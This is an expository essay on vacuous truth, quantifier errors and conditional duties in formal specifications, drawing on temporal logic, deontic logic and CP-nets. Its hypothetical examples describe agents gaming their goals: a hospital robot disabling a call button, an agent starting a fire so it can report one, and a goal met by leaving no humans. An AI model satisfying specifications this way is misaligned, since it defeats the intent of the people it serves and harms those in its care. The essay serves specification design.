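# Vacuous truth and quantifier mistakes when preferences are written in formal logic

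## How a formula can be true and demand nothing

A formal specification is a formula in formal logic that states which behaviours of a system are acceptable. Engineers write such formulas for operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries, and machine-learning researchers use them as goals for agents that learn from reward. They are useful because a program can check whether the system satisfies the formula, sometimes for every possible run. But a formula can hold for reasons its author never considered, and the check then passes even though the formula constrains little or nothing. This can happen when its condition never arises, when a "for all" or "there exists" is in the wrong place, or when its assumptions contradict each other.

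We can think of a specification as the set of a system's possible behaviours that a formula accepts. The formula constrains the system only by excluding behaviours. "The robot is on the ward or it is not" is true of every robot at every moment, so it excludes nothing and is useless as an instruction.

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) makes this idea precise for programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny specification consists of a precondition P, which the input must meet, and a postcondition Q, which relates the input to the output. For an input x, the specification admits every output in the set A(x) = {y : Q(x, y)}. One example is a method that should compute the smallest number of rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. Its postcondition is only result ≥ 0, so A(x) contains every non-negative whole number. For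 a ladder whose single rung is at height 463, with steps of at most 1, the original program returns 462. Dafny verifies this program, but it also verifies a second one that always returns 0.

### If and then

Logicians write "if p then q" as p → q, and call p the antecedent and q the consequent. On the standard reading, material implication, the truth of the whole depends on nothing but the truth of the two parts:

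| p | q | p → q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | **false** |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The conditional p → q is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is equivalent to ¬p ∨ q ("not p, or q").

Newcomers balk at the bottom two rows, where a conditional counts as true even though its antecedent is false. But everybody accepts that "if a number is greater than 5, it is greater than 3" is true of all whole numbers. For 6, both parts are true. For 4, the antecedent is false and the consequent is true, and for 2, both are false. If the statement holds for every number, the conditional has to be true in all three of these rows. Only a number greater than 5 but not greater than 3 could refute it, and that case is the second row.

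In everyday speech, most people reject "if 8 is odd, then 3 is prime", though the truth table makes it true. Logicians call a conditional vacuously true when it is true because its antecedent is false. Replacing the consequent with its negation, or with any other sentence, leaves such a conditional true.

### All, some and none

Quantifiers inherit this behaviour. ∀x means "for all x" and ∃x means "there exists an x". Modern logic writes "every S is P" as ∀x(Sx → Px), or "for anything x, if x is S then x is P", and "some S is P" as ∃x(Sx ∧ Px). If there is no S, then Sx is false for every x, so every instance of the conditional falls in the bottom half of the table and "every S is P" is true. "No S is P" is true for the same reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Square of Opposition* gives the example that contemporary logic counts both "all unicorns have horns" and "no unicorns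 have horns" as true. Programming languages follow the same rule, so Python's all() returns True for an empty list.

Aristotle read "every" differently. For him, "every S is P" is true only if there is at least one S, a condition called existential import. Syllogisms that everyone in the Aristotelian tradition accepted depend on this condition. One example is the inference from "every C is B" and "every C is A" to "some A is B", which is invalid if there may be no C.

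Aristotle's system is coherent even when a term is empty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* (1997). People now commonly argue that it collapses in that case. Suppose there is no S. Then "some S is P" is false, so its contradictory, "no S is P", is true. The traditional rules derive "some S is not P" from that, which requires an S to exist. But Aristotle worded this last form as "not every S is P". If "every S is P" is false because there is no S, then "not every S is P" is true.

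So no contradiction forced logicians to adopt the modern convention. It is also fairly recent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Traditional Square of Opposition*, the logician Alonzo Church found it implicit in Cayley in 1871 and explicit in Brentano in 1874 and Peirce in 1880. The case for it is mostly convenience. Scientists often want to state a generalisation before they know whether it has any instances, and some rules are meant to keep a class empty. Pima Open's *Module 3*, part of an open logic textbook, uses the example of a rule about deserters, whose whole purpose is that there should be none. For preferences, this means that a condition that never arises is sometimes a sign that the rule has worked, rather than a sign of trouble.

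A writer who wants the formula to require that at least one S exists can add that condition explicitly: ∀x(Sx → Px) ∧ ∃x Sx. This is easy to do, but the writer has to remember to do it.

### Statements about runs

Preferences about a robot concern what happens over time, so the formulas that express them are evaluated over traces. A trace is the sequence of states a system passes through in one run, finite if the run ends and infinite if it goes on forever. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for verifying programs in 1977, adds four operators to the ordinary connectives. Each operator describes what happens from a given moment in the trace onward.

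- G p, "always": p holds now and at every later moment. G ¬collision means that the robot never hits anything.
- F p, "eventually": p holds now or at some later moment. F charged means that the battery is full at some point.
- X p, "next": p holds one step from now. X beep means that the robot beeps at the next step.
- p U q, "until": q holds now or at some later moment, and p holds at every moment before that. With closed U arrived, the drug drawer stays closed until the robot arrives. Unlike a loose English "until", the formula also requires that the robot does arrive.

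A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first moment, and a system satisfies a formula if every trace it can produce satisfies it. G acts as a "for all" over moments and F as a "there exists", so their positions in a formula affect its meaning.

These letters can have different meanings elsewhere. F and G go back to the tense logic that the philosopher Arthur Prior developed in the 1950s, but his versions exclude the present moment (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Temporal Logic*, 1999), while LTL's include it. On a finite trace, the last moment has no successor, and Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, a paper on learning agents with temporal-logic specifications, counts X p as false there, whatever p is.

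### Three robots with perfect records

Suppose a hospital gives a robot one instruction: whenever a patient calls, come. In LTL this is

G(call → F come)

where call is true at any moment when a call signal reaches the robot, and come is true when the robot is at the patient's bedside. At every moment, either there is no call or the robot comes then or later. The only traces this excludes are those with a call after which the robot never comes.

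Three different robots satisfy the formula. The first waits in the corridor and comes each time a patient presses the button. The second stands on a ward where nobody calls, so it would satisfy the formula even if it couldn't move. The third has disabled the call button, so call stays false even when patients press it.

For the second and third robots, call is false at every moment, so call → F come is true at every moment, and so is the whole formula. (The third robot satisfies the formula only if it reaches the button before the first call or answers any calls that came earlier.) All three robots therefore count as compliant. The formula does not distinguish a ward that was already quiet from one that the robot made quiet, a difference that would matter greatly to a hospital.

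Bacchiani gives an example of this contrast on a small grid with holes in it. The agent must reach a goal, never enter a hole, and satisfy G(act → F reset), which means that whenever it visits a square labeled *act*, it must visit one labeled *reset* at that moment or later. One path visits *act* and then *reset*, while another avoids *act*. Both reach the goal in eight moves and satisfy the specification, so they have the same success rate and task reward.

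### Four faults

The second and third robots are cases of vacuous satisfaction, in which a specification holds although some part of it, here F come, plays no role in making it hold. According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), Beatty and Bryant gave the first formal definition in 1994, under the name of antecedent failure. It occurs in a formula of the form AG(p ⇒ q), where AG means "always, on every run the system could take", when p is false in every state the system can reach. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe vacuity more generally, as a property holding when it would still hold if it were made stronger. On the silent ward, one could replace F come with "false", which turns the instruction into G ¬call, and the check would still pass; model checking now uses this substitution as a formal test. Vacuity in this sense depends on both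 the formula and the system, so the same instruction may be vacuous on one ward but not on another.

A specification can also fail by being weak, meaning that it accepts behaviours its author meant to exclude, as result ≥ 0 does for the ladder. Suppose patients do call and the robot comes eleven days later. Every part of the formula now matters, since the robot would violate it by never coming. But the robot still satisfies the formula because F sets no deadline, and no hospital meant to accept such a delay. Silva and colleagues use a definition that a machine can apply without knowing anyone's intentions, which calls a specification weak if it admits more than one output for some input that meets the precondition. This definition also counts "find a route to bed 12" as weak, though the author of that instruction may be happy with any of several routes. The definition based on intentions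 avoids this mistake, but only someone who knows what the author wanted can apply it.

Contradictory assumptions are worse, because no change to the system can fix them. Imagine an engineer who is proving something about the night shift and assumes that every call lights the lamp over the door, that the lamps stay dark at night, and that at least one patient calls during the night. Each assumption is plausible alone, but they cannot all be true. Any statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose p and ¬p both hold. Then p implies "p or q" for any q, and ¬p and "p or q" together imply q. The engineer can therefore validly prove both that the robot always comes and that it never does.

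In a Dafny specification, the corresponding mistake is a precondition that no input meets. Silva and colleagues call this "vacuous", a word that has a different meaning in model checking. To check for it, they add the line *assert false* at the end of the code under test and run the verifier again. If the verifier proves that line, the assumptions leading up to it contradict each other. If it doesn't, the assumptions may still be contradictory, because the solver behind Dafny can miss a contradiction.

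The fourth fault is a specification that nothing can satisfy. If we add the clauses F call (a patient will call) and G ¬come (the robot must never go to a bedside) to the robot's instruction, no trace meets all three clauses. Silva and colleagues use the term "infeasible" for the analogous case in a program, where some input meets the precondition but no output would be acceptable.

Engineers usually notice this last fault. When a model checker finds a violation, it normally produces a counterexample, a concrete run that breaks the formula, and an engineer who gets one for every design she tries will eventually suspect the formula. With the other three faults, the check passes, so there is no counterexample to examine, and the result looks the same for the silent ward as for the busy one.

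The "usually" covers at least two exceptions. An impossible formula goes unnoticed when somebody assumes it instead of checking it, because every proof that relies on a contradictory assumption succeeds. The other exception needs only a conditional. Without F call, the robot in the example above has two orders: come whenever a patient calls, and never go to a bedside. These orders are logically consistent, though an engineer might expect them to clash and every robot to fail the check. Since the robot is forbidden to come, G(call → F come) can hold only if there is never a call, so the two orders together amount to G ¬call ∧ G ¬come. The robot on the silent ward passes if it stays away from the beds, as does the robot that disabled the button, and the only robot sure to fail is the one that comes when a patient calls.

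## Conditional preferences and duties written as material implication

The hospital cares what its robot does when a patient calls. The formula G(call → F come) means something slightly different, that the conditional is true at every moment, and the robot can make it true by preventing calls, which makes the antecedent false. The same problem arises without temporal operators whenever somebody writes "if p, I prefer q" as p → q.

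### Three ways to score a fire

Let f stand for "there is a fire" and c for "the agent calls the fire brigade". Each can be true or false, which gives four possible worlds, or complete ways for things to turn out. A householder tells the agent, "If there is a fire, I'd like you to call the brigade." The table compares three ways to encode that sentence.

| World | Score for f → c | Score for f ∧ c | c above ¬c, among fires only |
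|---|---|---|---|
| fire, call | 1 | 1 | better of the two fires |
| fire, no call | 0 | 0 | worse of the two fires |
| no fire, call | 1 | 0 | unranked |
| no fire, no call | 1 | 0 | unranked |

An agent that maximises the score for f → c only has to avoid a fire with no call. If there is a fire one night in a hundred, an agent that never calls expects 0.99 per night. An agent that calls at every fire gets 1, but so does one that calls every night. The score also gives the agent no reason to prevent a fire that it intends to report, because a house that burns with the fire brigade on its way scores the same as one that never caught fire.

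Scoring f ∧ c (there is a fire and the agent calls) is worse, because an agent that waits for fires and reports them has an expected score of 0.01 per night, while an agent that lights a fire and then calls scores 1.

The ranking in the last column compares only the two worlds with a fire. Once a fire has started and nobody can undo it, an agent with this ranking calls the brigade. It has no reason to start or prevent a fire. The ranking isn't yet a score, because it requires only that "fire, call" score higher than "fire, no call", as it does under both f → c and f ∧ c. Somebody still has to decide how to score the worlds without a fire. Scoring a quiet night 3, a needless call 2, a fire with a call 1 and a fire without one 0 produces roughly the agent that householders have in mind. The householder's sentence contains only the comparison between 1 and 0. The other comparisons are common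 knowledge about fires, which the householder didn't think to mention.

### Chisholm's puzzle

Philosophers ran into the same problem when they formalized duties. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, began with attempts to combine an "ought" that applies to single sentences with the material conditional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, Ernst Mally tried this first, and Georg Henrik von Wright made similar failed attempts in 1951.

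Standard deontic logic adds an operator O, "it ought to be that", to ordinary propositional logic. *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* (Loewer and Belzer, 1983) lists its axioms: logical truths ought to hold; if p → q ought to hold and p ought to hold, then q ought to hold; and if p ought to hold, then it is false that ¬p ought to hold, which rules out conflicting duties. On the usual interpretation, Op is true when p is true in every morally perfect world.

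In 1963 Roderick Chisholm noticed that this leaves out a familiar kind of duty, the kind that arises because somebody has already failed in another. Nobody apologises in a morally perfect world, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm* points out, since nobody there has done anything wrong. So "Smith ought to apologise" comes out false whatever Smith has done. Chisholm called such duties contrary-to-duty imperatives, and he illustrated them with four sentences, here in slightly plainer English:

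1. It ought to be that Jones goes to help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

Saint Croix and Thomason (2014), in *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts*, remark that the situation Chisholm describes is not unusual. His four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. A good translation into formal logic should preserve both features.

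Here g means "he goes" and t means "he tells them". The wording suggests the formulas Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t and ¬g. But Og and O(g → t) together give Ot, while ¬g → O¬t and ¬g give O¬t. So Jones both ought to tell them and ought not to, which contradicts the axiom against conflicting duties.

Could the "ought" go somewhere else? Each conditional offers two places for it, around the whole conditional or on the consequent alone, so there are four combinations. Loewer and Belzer go through them and find that none works:

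| "If he goes, he tells" | "If he stays, he doesn't tell" | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | the four sentences contradict each other |
| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | g → Ot follows from ¬g |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | O(¬g → ¬t) follows from Og |
| g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | both conditionals follow from the other two sentences |

The entry g → Ot is vacuously true, because Jones doesn't go.

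With O(¬g → ¬t), the vacuity is inside the "ought", where it is harder to see. The derivation takes three steps, and it works for any sentence x:

- g → (¬g → x) is a logical truth. It could be false only if g were true and ¬g → x were false, and the latter would need ¬g to be true as well.
- Logical truths ought to hold, so O(g → (¬g → x)).
- "Ought" distributes over the conditional, so Og gives O(¬g → x).

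If Jones ought to go, then it also ought to be that if he stays at home he keeps quiet, that if he stays at home he announces his arrival, and that if he stays at home he burns his neighbours' house down. O covers only morally perfect worlds, and Jones goes in all of them, so the antecedent ¬g is false in every one. The conditionals are therefore satisfied vacuously, just as the silent ward's robot was vacuously compliant. The primary duty thus leaves the duty meant for its breach with no content. If an author writes "the robot must never hit anyone", then adding "it must be that if the robot hits someone, it calls a nurse" has no effect in this logic.

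Putting the "ought" on the consequent alone gives Jones a real duty once he has stayed at home, but it also creates a problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains it with a promise. Suppose you ought to keep a promise to help a friend on Friday, and if you break it, you ought to apologise on Saturday. If you break the promise, the logic yields both duties, and hence the single duty to keep the promise and apologise for breaking it. Philosophers call this the pragmatic oddity. Dropping the axiom against conflicting duties does not help much. In Chisholm's case, Ot and O¬t would then both hold, and the remaining axioms would derive Or from them for every r, so everything would become obligatory.

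Even a perfect analysis of "if" would leave part of the problem unsolved. Saint Croix and Thomason give a version without any conditional, in which Jones ought to help his neighbours but won't, and so he ought to tell them that he won't. In standard deontic logic, these two duties combine into a single duty to help them and tell them that he won't.

### The best of the worlds that remain

Most repairs use von Wright's two-place operator O(q/p), which logicians call dyadic obligation and read as "q is obligatory, given p". Sven Danielsson in 1968 and Bengt Hansson in 1969 began to interpret it with a ranking of worlds instead of a single division between perfect and imperfect ones. Parent (2021), in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, defines O(q/p) as true when q holds in all the best worlds in which p holds. An unconditional duty Oq is O(q/⊤), where ⊤ is any logical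 truth and therefore holds in every world.

Lewis (2000) uses the example of a robbery to motivate the idea in *Papers in ethics and social philosophy*, which reprints his 1974 paper on these operators. You ought not to be robbed, so you ought not to be robbed and then helped. But given that you have been robbed, you ought to be helped. The robbery rules out the best worlds, and you are helped in the best of those that remain.

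For Jones, Parent uses a model with four worlds. In the best, he goes and tells. Below it are the world where he goes without telling and the world where he stays at home and keeps quiet. In the worst, he says he is coming and stays at home. In this model Og, O(t/g) and O(¬t/¬g) are all true, and they remain true in the two worlds where he doesn't go. The duty that applies if he doesn't go is no longer vacuous, because O(t/¬g) is false. Likewise, in the householder's ranking from 3 down to 0, O(c/f) is true and O(¬c/f) is false, whether or not a fire breaks out.

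This success depends on giving up two inferences that seem harmless. The first, factual detachment, goes from O(q/p) and p to Oq. If Jones stays at home, it would give O¬t, even though t holds in the best world overall. The second, strengthening the antecedent, goes from O(q/p) to O(q/p ∧ r). It would turn Ot into O(t/¬g), a duty to announce a visit that won't happen.

Losing factual detachment is a problem for anyone who wants to act on a conditional duty. Loewer and Belzer object that a system like Lewis's cannot express what somebody actually ought to do now, because it describes what holds in the best worlds, and the actual world may be far from those. They also examine a system by Azizah al-Hibri that does allow factual detachment. It gives the right answer after the person fails to visit, but it implies that the person never had a duty to call ahead, even while visiting was still possible.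 Loewer and Belzer's own proposal attaches a time to each duty. At first the person has a duty to visit and to call ahead, and once it is settled that the person will not visit, the duty is not to call.

Saint Croix and Thomason get a similar effect by letting "ought" range over the options still open, and they test it on a card game. In each of two rounds, Jones chooses between the same two cards, a queen and a 2. He gets $500 for choosing the queen twice, $350 for the 2 twice, $250 for the 2 and then the queen, and nothing for the queen and then the 2. At the start he ought to choose the queen. If he takes the 2 instead, the most he can still get is $350, so in the second round he ought to take the 2 again.

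Saint Croix and Thomason build conditional duties from an ordinary "if" and an ordinary "ought", whereas O(q/p) is a single unit whose meaning doesn't come from its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* presents a dilemma in which either "if p, then ought q" is an idiom of this kind, or factual detachment holds and a person who is going to behave badly acquires duties to behave slightly less badly. Saint Croix and Thomason's account has a different drawback, since it makes factual detachment safe only if asserting p first removes the worlds without p from consideration.

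### When there is no best world

Dyadic obligation depends only on worlds where p is true, so it isn't vacuous merely because p doesn't happen. If p is impossible, however, there are no such worlds. Lewis reports that Hansson made O(q/p) true for every q in this case, as did Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen, while Bas van Fraassen made it false. Lewis sided with van Fraassen but thought the choice arbitrary. He wrote "The mind boggles" about what ought to be the case given that 0 = 1, and he showed that either operator can define the other.

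The choice matters a little to someone checking a specification. If vacuous obligations are true, an impossible condition makes both "given a fire, call" and "given a fire, don't call" true, and neither will attract attention. If they are false, a check that O(c/f) holds will fail, which at least prompts someone to look. Permissions then become vacuously true instead. Lewis defines "q is permitted, given p" as the denial that ¬q is obligatory given p, so an impossible condition makes everything permissible.

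Whether a condition is impossible also depends on which worlds the modeller includes. If the model of the silent ward contains only the runs that this ward can produce, no world contains a call, and a dyadic duty to come when called is as empty as the material conditional. The duty has content only if the modeller also includes runs in which patients call, even if no patient ever does.

An incomplete ranking can cause the same failure even when p is possible. Parent distinguishes two meanings of "best". An optimal world is at least as good as every other, while a maximal world is one that no other world beats. The two meanings coincide if every pair of worlds is comparable, but the ranking in the last column of the fire table leaves most pairs incomparable. No world there is at least as good as all the others, so if "best" means optimal, the set of best worlds is empty. Every unconditional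 duty is then vacuously true, including the duty to have a fire and the duty to have none. If "best" means maximal, the three worlds other than "fire, no call" are best. Neither duty about fires then holds, but the unconditional duty O(f → c) does.

Infinite rankings also cause trouble. If a robot could always have arrived a little sooner, there may be no best arrival. Lewis's definition requires only that some world with p and q rank above every world with p and ¬q, so it works without a best world. However, it can yield an infinite list of duties, and no single world fulfils them all.

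### Preferences for machines

Computer scientists took up conditional "oughts" in the early 1990s to give goals to planning programs. Pearl (1993), in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, proposed an account of "You ought to do A, if C" based on decision theory. Boutilier (1994), in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, instead used deontic logic's ranking of worlds to represent a user's preferences. He writes I(q|p), "ideally q, given p", when q holds in the most preferred p-worlds. This matches Hansson's semantics, including in counting the statement as true when p is impossible.

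If p is possible, I(q|p) and I(¬q|p) contradict each other in this logic, as one would expect of opposite preferences. The material implications p → q and p → ¬q don't, since both are true whenever p is false.

Boutilier avoids factual detachment. He might prefer to take an umbrella if it rains, but not if it rains and he drives to work. If rain alone were enough to detach a preference for the umbrella, that preference would remain even when he drives. So he considers everything the agent knows and asks what holds in the most preferred worlds where all of it is true. If the agent knows about both the rain and the drive, it leaves the umbrella at home.

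Irrelevant facts can now block a conclusion. Suppose the only stated preference is that a part should be painted if it is blemished. An agent that knows a part is blemished concludes that it should paint the part. If it also knows which warehouse the part is going to, it can't conclude this, because the stated preference doesn't rule out an exception for that warehouse.

To restore the conclusion, Boutilier completes the ranking with System Z, which places every world as high as the stated preferences allow. Under the householder's one sentence, I(c|f), only "fire, no call" has to rank below another world, so the other three tie at the top. The result is exactly the score for f → c, so the default assumption brings back the material implication that the conditional operator had avoided.

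Boutilier defends the assumption by arguing that an agent in a given situation shouldn't take on restrictions that nobody asked for. That is reasonable as long as the situation is fixed. But if the agent can decide whether there will be a fire, the tie gives it no reason to prefer a night without a fire to starting one and then making the telephone call. Boutilier warns that when the agent can control the condition, changing it may be better than doing what the preference recommends. However, the agent can tell whether it is better only if someone has ranked the worlds where the condition holds against those where it doesn't.

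Boutilier also acknowledges another weakness of System Z. An agent that has violated one of two independent preferences no longer has any reason to respect the other. For example, a robot that should keep a corridor clear and a drug drawer closed would have no reason to keep the drawer closed once the corridor is blocked.

Other default assumptions are possible. *Qualitative Decision Theory* (Tan and Pearl, 1994) gives conditional desires a strength and lets more specific desires override general ones. According to Boutilier, Tan and Pearl think worlds nobody has mentioned should tend toward indifference instead of toward the top of the ranking. This requires a neutral point on the scale. Its position matters because if a quiet night is neutral and a fire with a call ranks above neutral, the agent has a reason to light the fire.

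Sometimes an author unintentionally expresses a preference about the condition itself. Boutilier observes that "ideally an umbrella, given rain" and "ideally no umbrella" together imply "ideally no rain". The hospital's two orders, to come whenever a patient calls and never to go to a bedside, have the same kind of consequence when the staff state them as preferences. If one of the best worlds contained a call, it would also be among the best of the worlds with calls, so the robot would have to both come and stay away in it. So none of the best worlds contains a call, and the robot can deduce that the hospital would prefer its patients not to call. The staff can avoid this by stating the second preference conditionally, as I(¬come|¬call), which leaves open whether calls are good or bad.

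### Preferences with all else equal

Conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, encourage authors to state preferences that a single conditional sentence leaves out. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, read each conditional preference as holding "all else being equal". The author draws a graph with an arrow from each variable to those whose preferences depend on it, then gives every variable a table. In the fire example, an arrow runs from f to c. The table for f has one line, which ranks no fire above a fire. The table for c has two lines. One ranks a call above no call if there is a fire, and the other ranks no call above a call if there isn't.

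Each line compares worlds that differ in only one variable, and the comparisons chain together. A quiet night is better than a needless call, which is better than a fire with a call, which is better than a fire without one. These three comparisons, which a person could plausibly make, produce the ranking the householder had in mind. Boutilier and colleagues consider this representation compact and arguably natural in many circumstances, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* describes CP-nets as a balance between expressive power and efficient computation.

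If the author leaves the table for f blank, no chain connects the worlds with a fire to those without one, and the agent again has an incomplete ranking. If the author fills it in carelessly, the agent has an incentive to act on the stated preference, because the graph does not distinguish variables that the agent controls from those it should leave alone. In a CP-net for the hospital ward at night, a harmless-looking statement such as "quiet is better than calls, all else equal" puts the world with no calls and no visits at the top, and a robot can get there by disabling the button.

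An impossible condition causes no contradiction in a CP-net. If a fire can never happen, the line for a fire still stays in the table and compares two worlds that the agent can never reach. Because that line looks like any other, the author gets no warning that its condition is impossible.

### "If you break it, mend it"

For some conditionals, the author hopes the agent will avoid the antecedent. A cleaning robot that follows "if you break it, mend it" by never breaking anything has done nothing wrong. The same holds for contrary-to-duty obligations generally, because their condition is itself a breach of duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples include apologising to a friend you have hurt and paying a fine for library books you return late.

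Even here, p → q is true both when the vase was never broken and when it was broken and glued. An owner who prefers the unbroken vase needs a separate preference against breakages, ranked so that a mended vase comes second. Other people are indifferent between the two ways of satisfying their rule. A car-hire firm whose rule is "if you keep the car another day, pay for another day" may be equally happy whether the customer returns the car or keeps it and pays, and if so, the material conditional is a faithful translation.

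How the agent makes the antecedent false can also matter. A householder would be glad if the agent cleared oily rags out of the garage, but much less glad if it unplugged the smoke detector. Whether unplugging the detector counts as compliance depends on whether f stands for a fire or for an alarm. The robot has hardly any good way to prevent a patient's call, because a patient whose call button is disabled still has the need but can't make it known. A dyadic duty to come, given a call, doesn't rule out disabling the button either, because it depends only on a comparison of worlds in which the call gets through, so the hospital has to state separately that the button should keep working.

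## Quantifier mistakes: wrong connective, wrong order, empty domain

Most preferences contain "every", "some" or "any". To turn these words into ∀ and ∃, a writer has to make three choices that English leaves largely unspecified: which connective to use with each quantifier, what order to put the quantifiers in, and how much of the formula each one governs (its scope).

To see the effect of a mistake, we can list every situation that could arise in a very small world and count how many of them a formula allows. The counts show how much the formula excludes, but they aren't probabilities, since some situations are much more likely than others.

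### The wrong connective

In an example ward with three people, each person may or may not be a nurse and may or may not be awake. This gives four possibilities per person and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 situations.

| Sentence | Formula | Situations it admits, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Some nurse is awake | ∃x(Nurse(x) ∧ Awake(x)) | 37 |
| the same, with → by mistake | ∃x(Nurse(x) → Awake(x)) | 63 |
| Every nurse is awake | ∀x(Nurse(x) → Awake(x)) | 27 |
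| the same, with ∧ by mistake | ∀x(Nurse(x) ∧ Awake(x)) | 1 |

"Some nurse is awake" is false when none of the three people is an awake nurse. That leaves three possibilities for each person, so the sentence is false in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 situations and true in the other 37. With → in place of ∧, one person who isn't a nurse is enough to make the formula true, because the conditional is vacuously true of that person. A ward with three sleeping patients and no nurse therefore satisfies it. The formula is false only when all three people are sleeping nurses. With ten people on the ward, it is false in only one of 1,048,576 situations.

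The mistake is easy to make because → is the right connective for "every". A writer who has just formalized "every nurse is awake" and now needs "some" may change ∀ to ∃ and keep the →. The opposite mistake, using ∧ after ∀, requires everyone on the ward, including the patients, to be an awake nurse. Any real ward violates that, so somebody will probably notice the error.

Counting the situations a formula admits doesn't always reveal a mistake. If the writer swaps the two halves of "every nurse is awake", the result is ∀x(Awake(x) → Nurse(x)), "everyone who is awake is a nurse". Both formulas admit 27 situations, but they have only 8 in common. The situations that only the swapped formula admits include the ward with three sleeping nurses.

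Formulas of the form ∃x(P → Q) appear in data used to train and test language models. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from FOLIO, a collection of short English stories that experts translated into first-order logic. FOLIO renders "Some musicians love music" as ∃x(Musician(x) → Love(x, music)), which is true if the domain contains anything that isn't a musician, even if no musician loves music. In the paper's test, OpenAI's o3-mini translated the sentence with ∧ instead of →.

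The guidelines for the people checking MALLS, a set of 28,000 sentences and formulas that GPT-4 generated, allow the mistake. They accept three translations of "A turtle has a shell and can swim", all beginning with ∃x and joining "turtle" to the rest with ∧, → or ↔ ("if and only if"). If P stands for being a turtle and Q for having a shell and being able to swim, these translations are true in 37, 63 and 56 of the 64 situations, respectively. The natural reading, that all turtles have shells and can swim, is true in 27.

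### The wrong order

Suppose a factory has three robots and three supervisors, and its safety rule is "some supervisor can stop every robot". There are nine pairs of a supervisor and a robot. In each pair the supervisor either can or can't stop the robot, so there are 2⁹ = 512 situations. The sentence has two readings:

- ∃y∀x CanStop(y, x): there is one supervisor who can stop all the robots. This admits 169 situations.
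- ∀x∃y CanStop(y, x): for each robot there is a supervisor who can stop it, perhaps a different one each time. This admits 343.

For the weaker reading, each robot needs a non-empty set of supervisors who can stop it. There are seven such sets for each robot, so the weaker reading holds in 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 situations. The stronger reading fails when every supervisor has at least one robot that he or she can't stop. That also happens in 343 situations, so the stronger reading holds in the remaining 169.

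Every situation that satisfies the stronger formula also satisfies the weaker one, so a writer who means the stronger but writes the weaker allows 174 extra situations. In one of them, each supervisor has the key to a different robot. This satisfies the weaker formula, but a supervisor alone on the night shift can stop only one of the three robots. The gap widens as the numbers of robots and supervisors grow. With ten of each, the weaker formula allows about 99% of situations and the stronger one about 1%.

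English allows both readings. In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) give the example "Every student read a book", where the students may or may not all have read the same book. Their program checks a formula against the readings that a hand-built grammar of English allows. In their tests, it accepted the "for each" reading of five sentences of the form "Some A R every B", although the benchmark's answer had the quantifiers in the other order. Clark and Katz argue that the benchmark was too narrow because it allowed only one answer. Accepting either reading is fair to the translator, but it doesn't help the factory, which presumably had one of the two rules in mind.

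The full version of the stronger rule also needs predicates for supervisors and robots: ∃y(Supervisor(y) ∧ ∀x(Robot(x) → CanStop(y, x))). Here ∃ goes with ∧ and ∀ goes with →, so both kinds of connective mistake can occur in one line.

### A bracket in the wrong place

The intended formula for "If anyone is hurt, stop" is ∀x(Hurt(x) → Stop), which means that for each person, if that person is hurt, the robot stops. With three people, each hurt or unhurt, and a robot that either stops or doesn't, there are 16 possible situations. The formula is true in 9 of them: the 8 in which the robot stops, and the one in which it doesn't stop and nobody is hurt.

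Moving one bracket gives (∀x Hurt(x)) → Stop, "if everyone is hurt, stop". This admits 15 of the 16 situations, excluding only the one in which all three people are hurt and the robot carries on. If two people are hurt, the robot may keep going. In an empty ward, "everyone is hurt" is vacuously true, so the robot has to stop even though there is nobody it could have injured. The intended formula lets it carry on.

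A writer who correctly reads "anyone" in this sentence as "someone" can still reach the same wrong rule by writing ∃x(Hurt(x) → Stop). With → inside the scope of ∃, one unhurt person makes the formula true, and it too admits 15 situations. The existential version works only if the quantifier stays inside the "if" part, as in (∃x Hurt(x)) → Stop, which is equivalent to the intended formula.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) lists the misplaced bracket among the ways a translation into logic can go wrong. It also lists the dropped antecedent, where ∀x(P(x) → Q(x)) becomes ∀x Q(x). On the ward, that turns "every nurse is awake" into "everyone is awake", which requires the patients to be awake too and is true in only 8 of the 64 situations.

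### When the class is empty

"Every human is happy" is written ∀x(Human(x) → Happy(x)), the same form as "every nurse is awake". In a world of three beings, each either human or not and either happy or not, the formula holds in 27 of the 64 possible situations, and 8 of those 27 contain no humans. An agent with this formula as its goal can achieve it by making every human happy or by ensuring that there are no humans.

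The standard semantics of first-order logic offers little protection against vacuous truth. Clark and Katz, like Brunello and colleagues, follow the textbook convention that a domain, the collection of things the quantifiers range over, contains at least one object, but that object could be a chair rather than a human. A writer might let the quantifier range over humans alone, but in languages like Python that range can be empty.

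Adding an existence clause, ∃x Human(x), removes the 8 situations without humans and leaves 19, of which 12 contain exactly one human. The clause rules out extinction, but one contented survivor still satisfies the goal, and so does a population that has entirely replaced the old one.

A writer who cares about particular people has to say so. One way is to require that everyone who is human now will still be alive, and happy, at some later date:

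∀x(HumanNow(x) → (HumanLater(x) ∧ HappyLater(x)))

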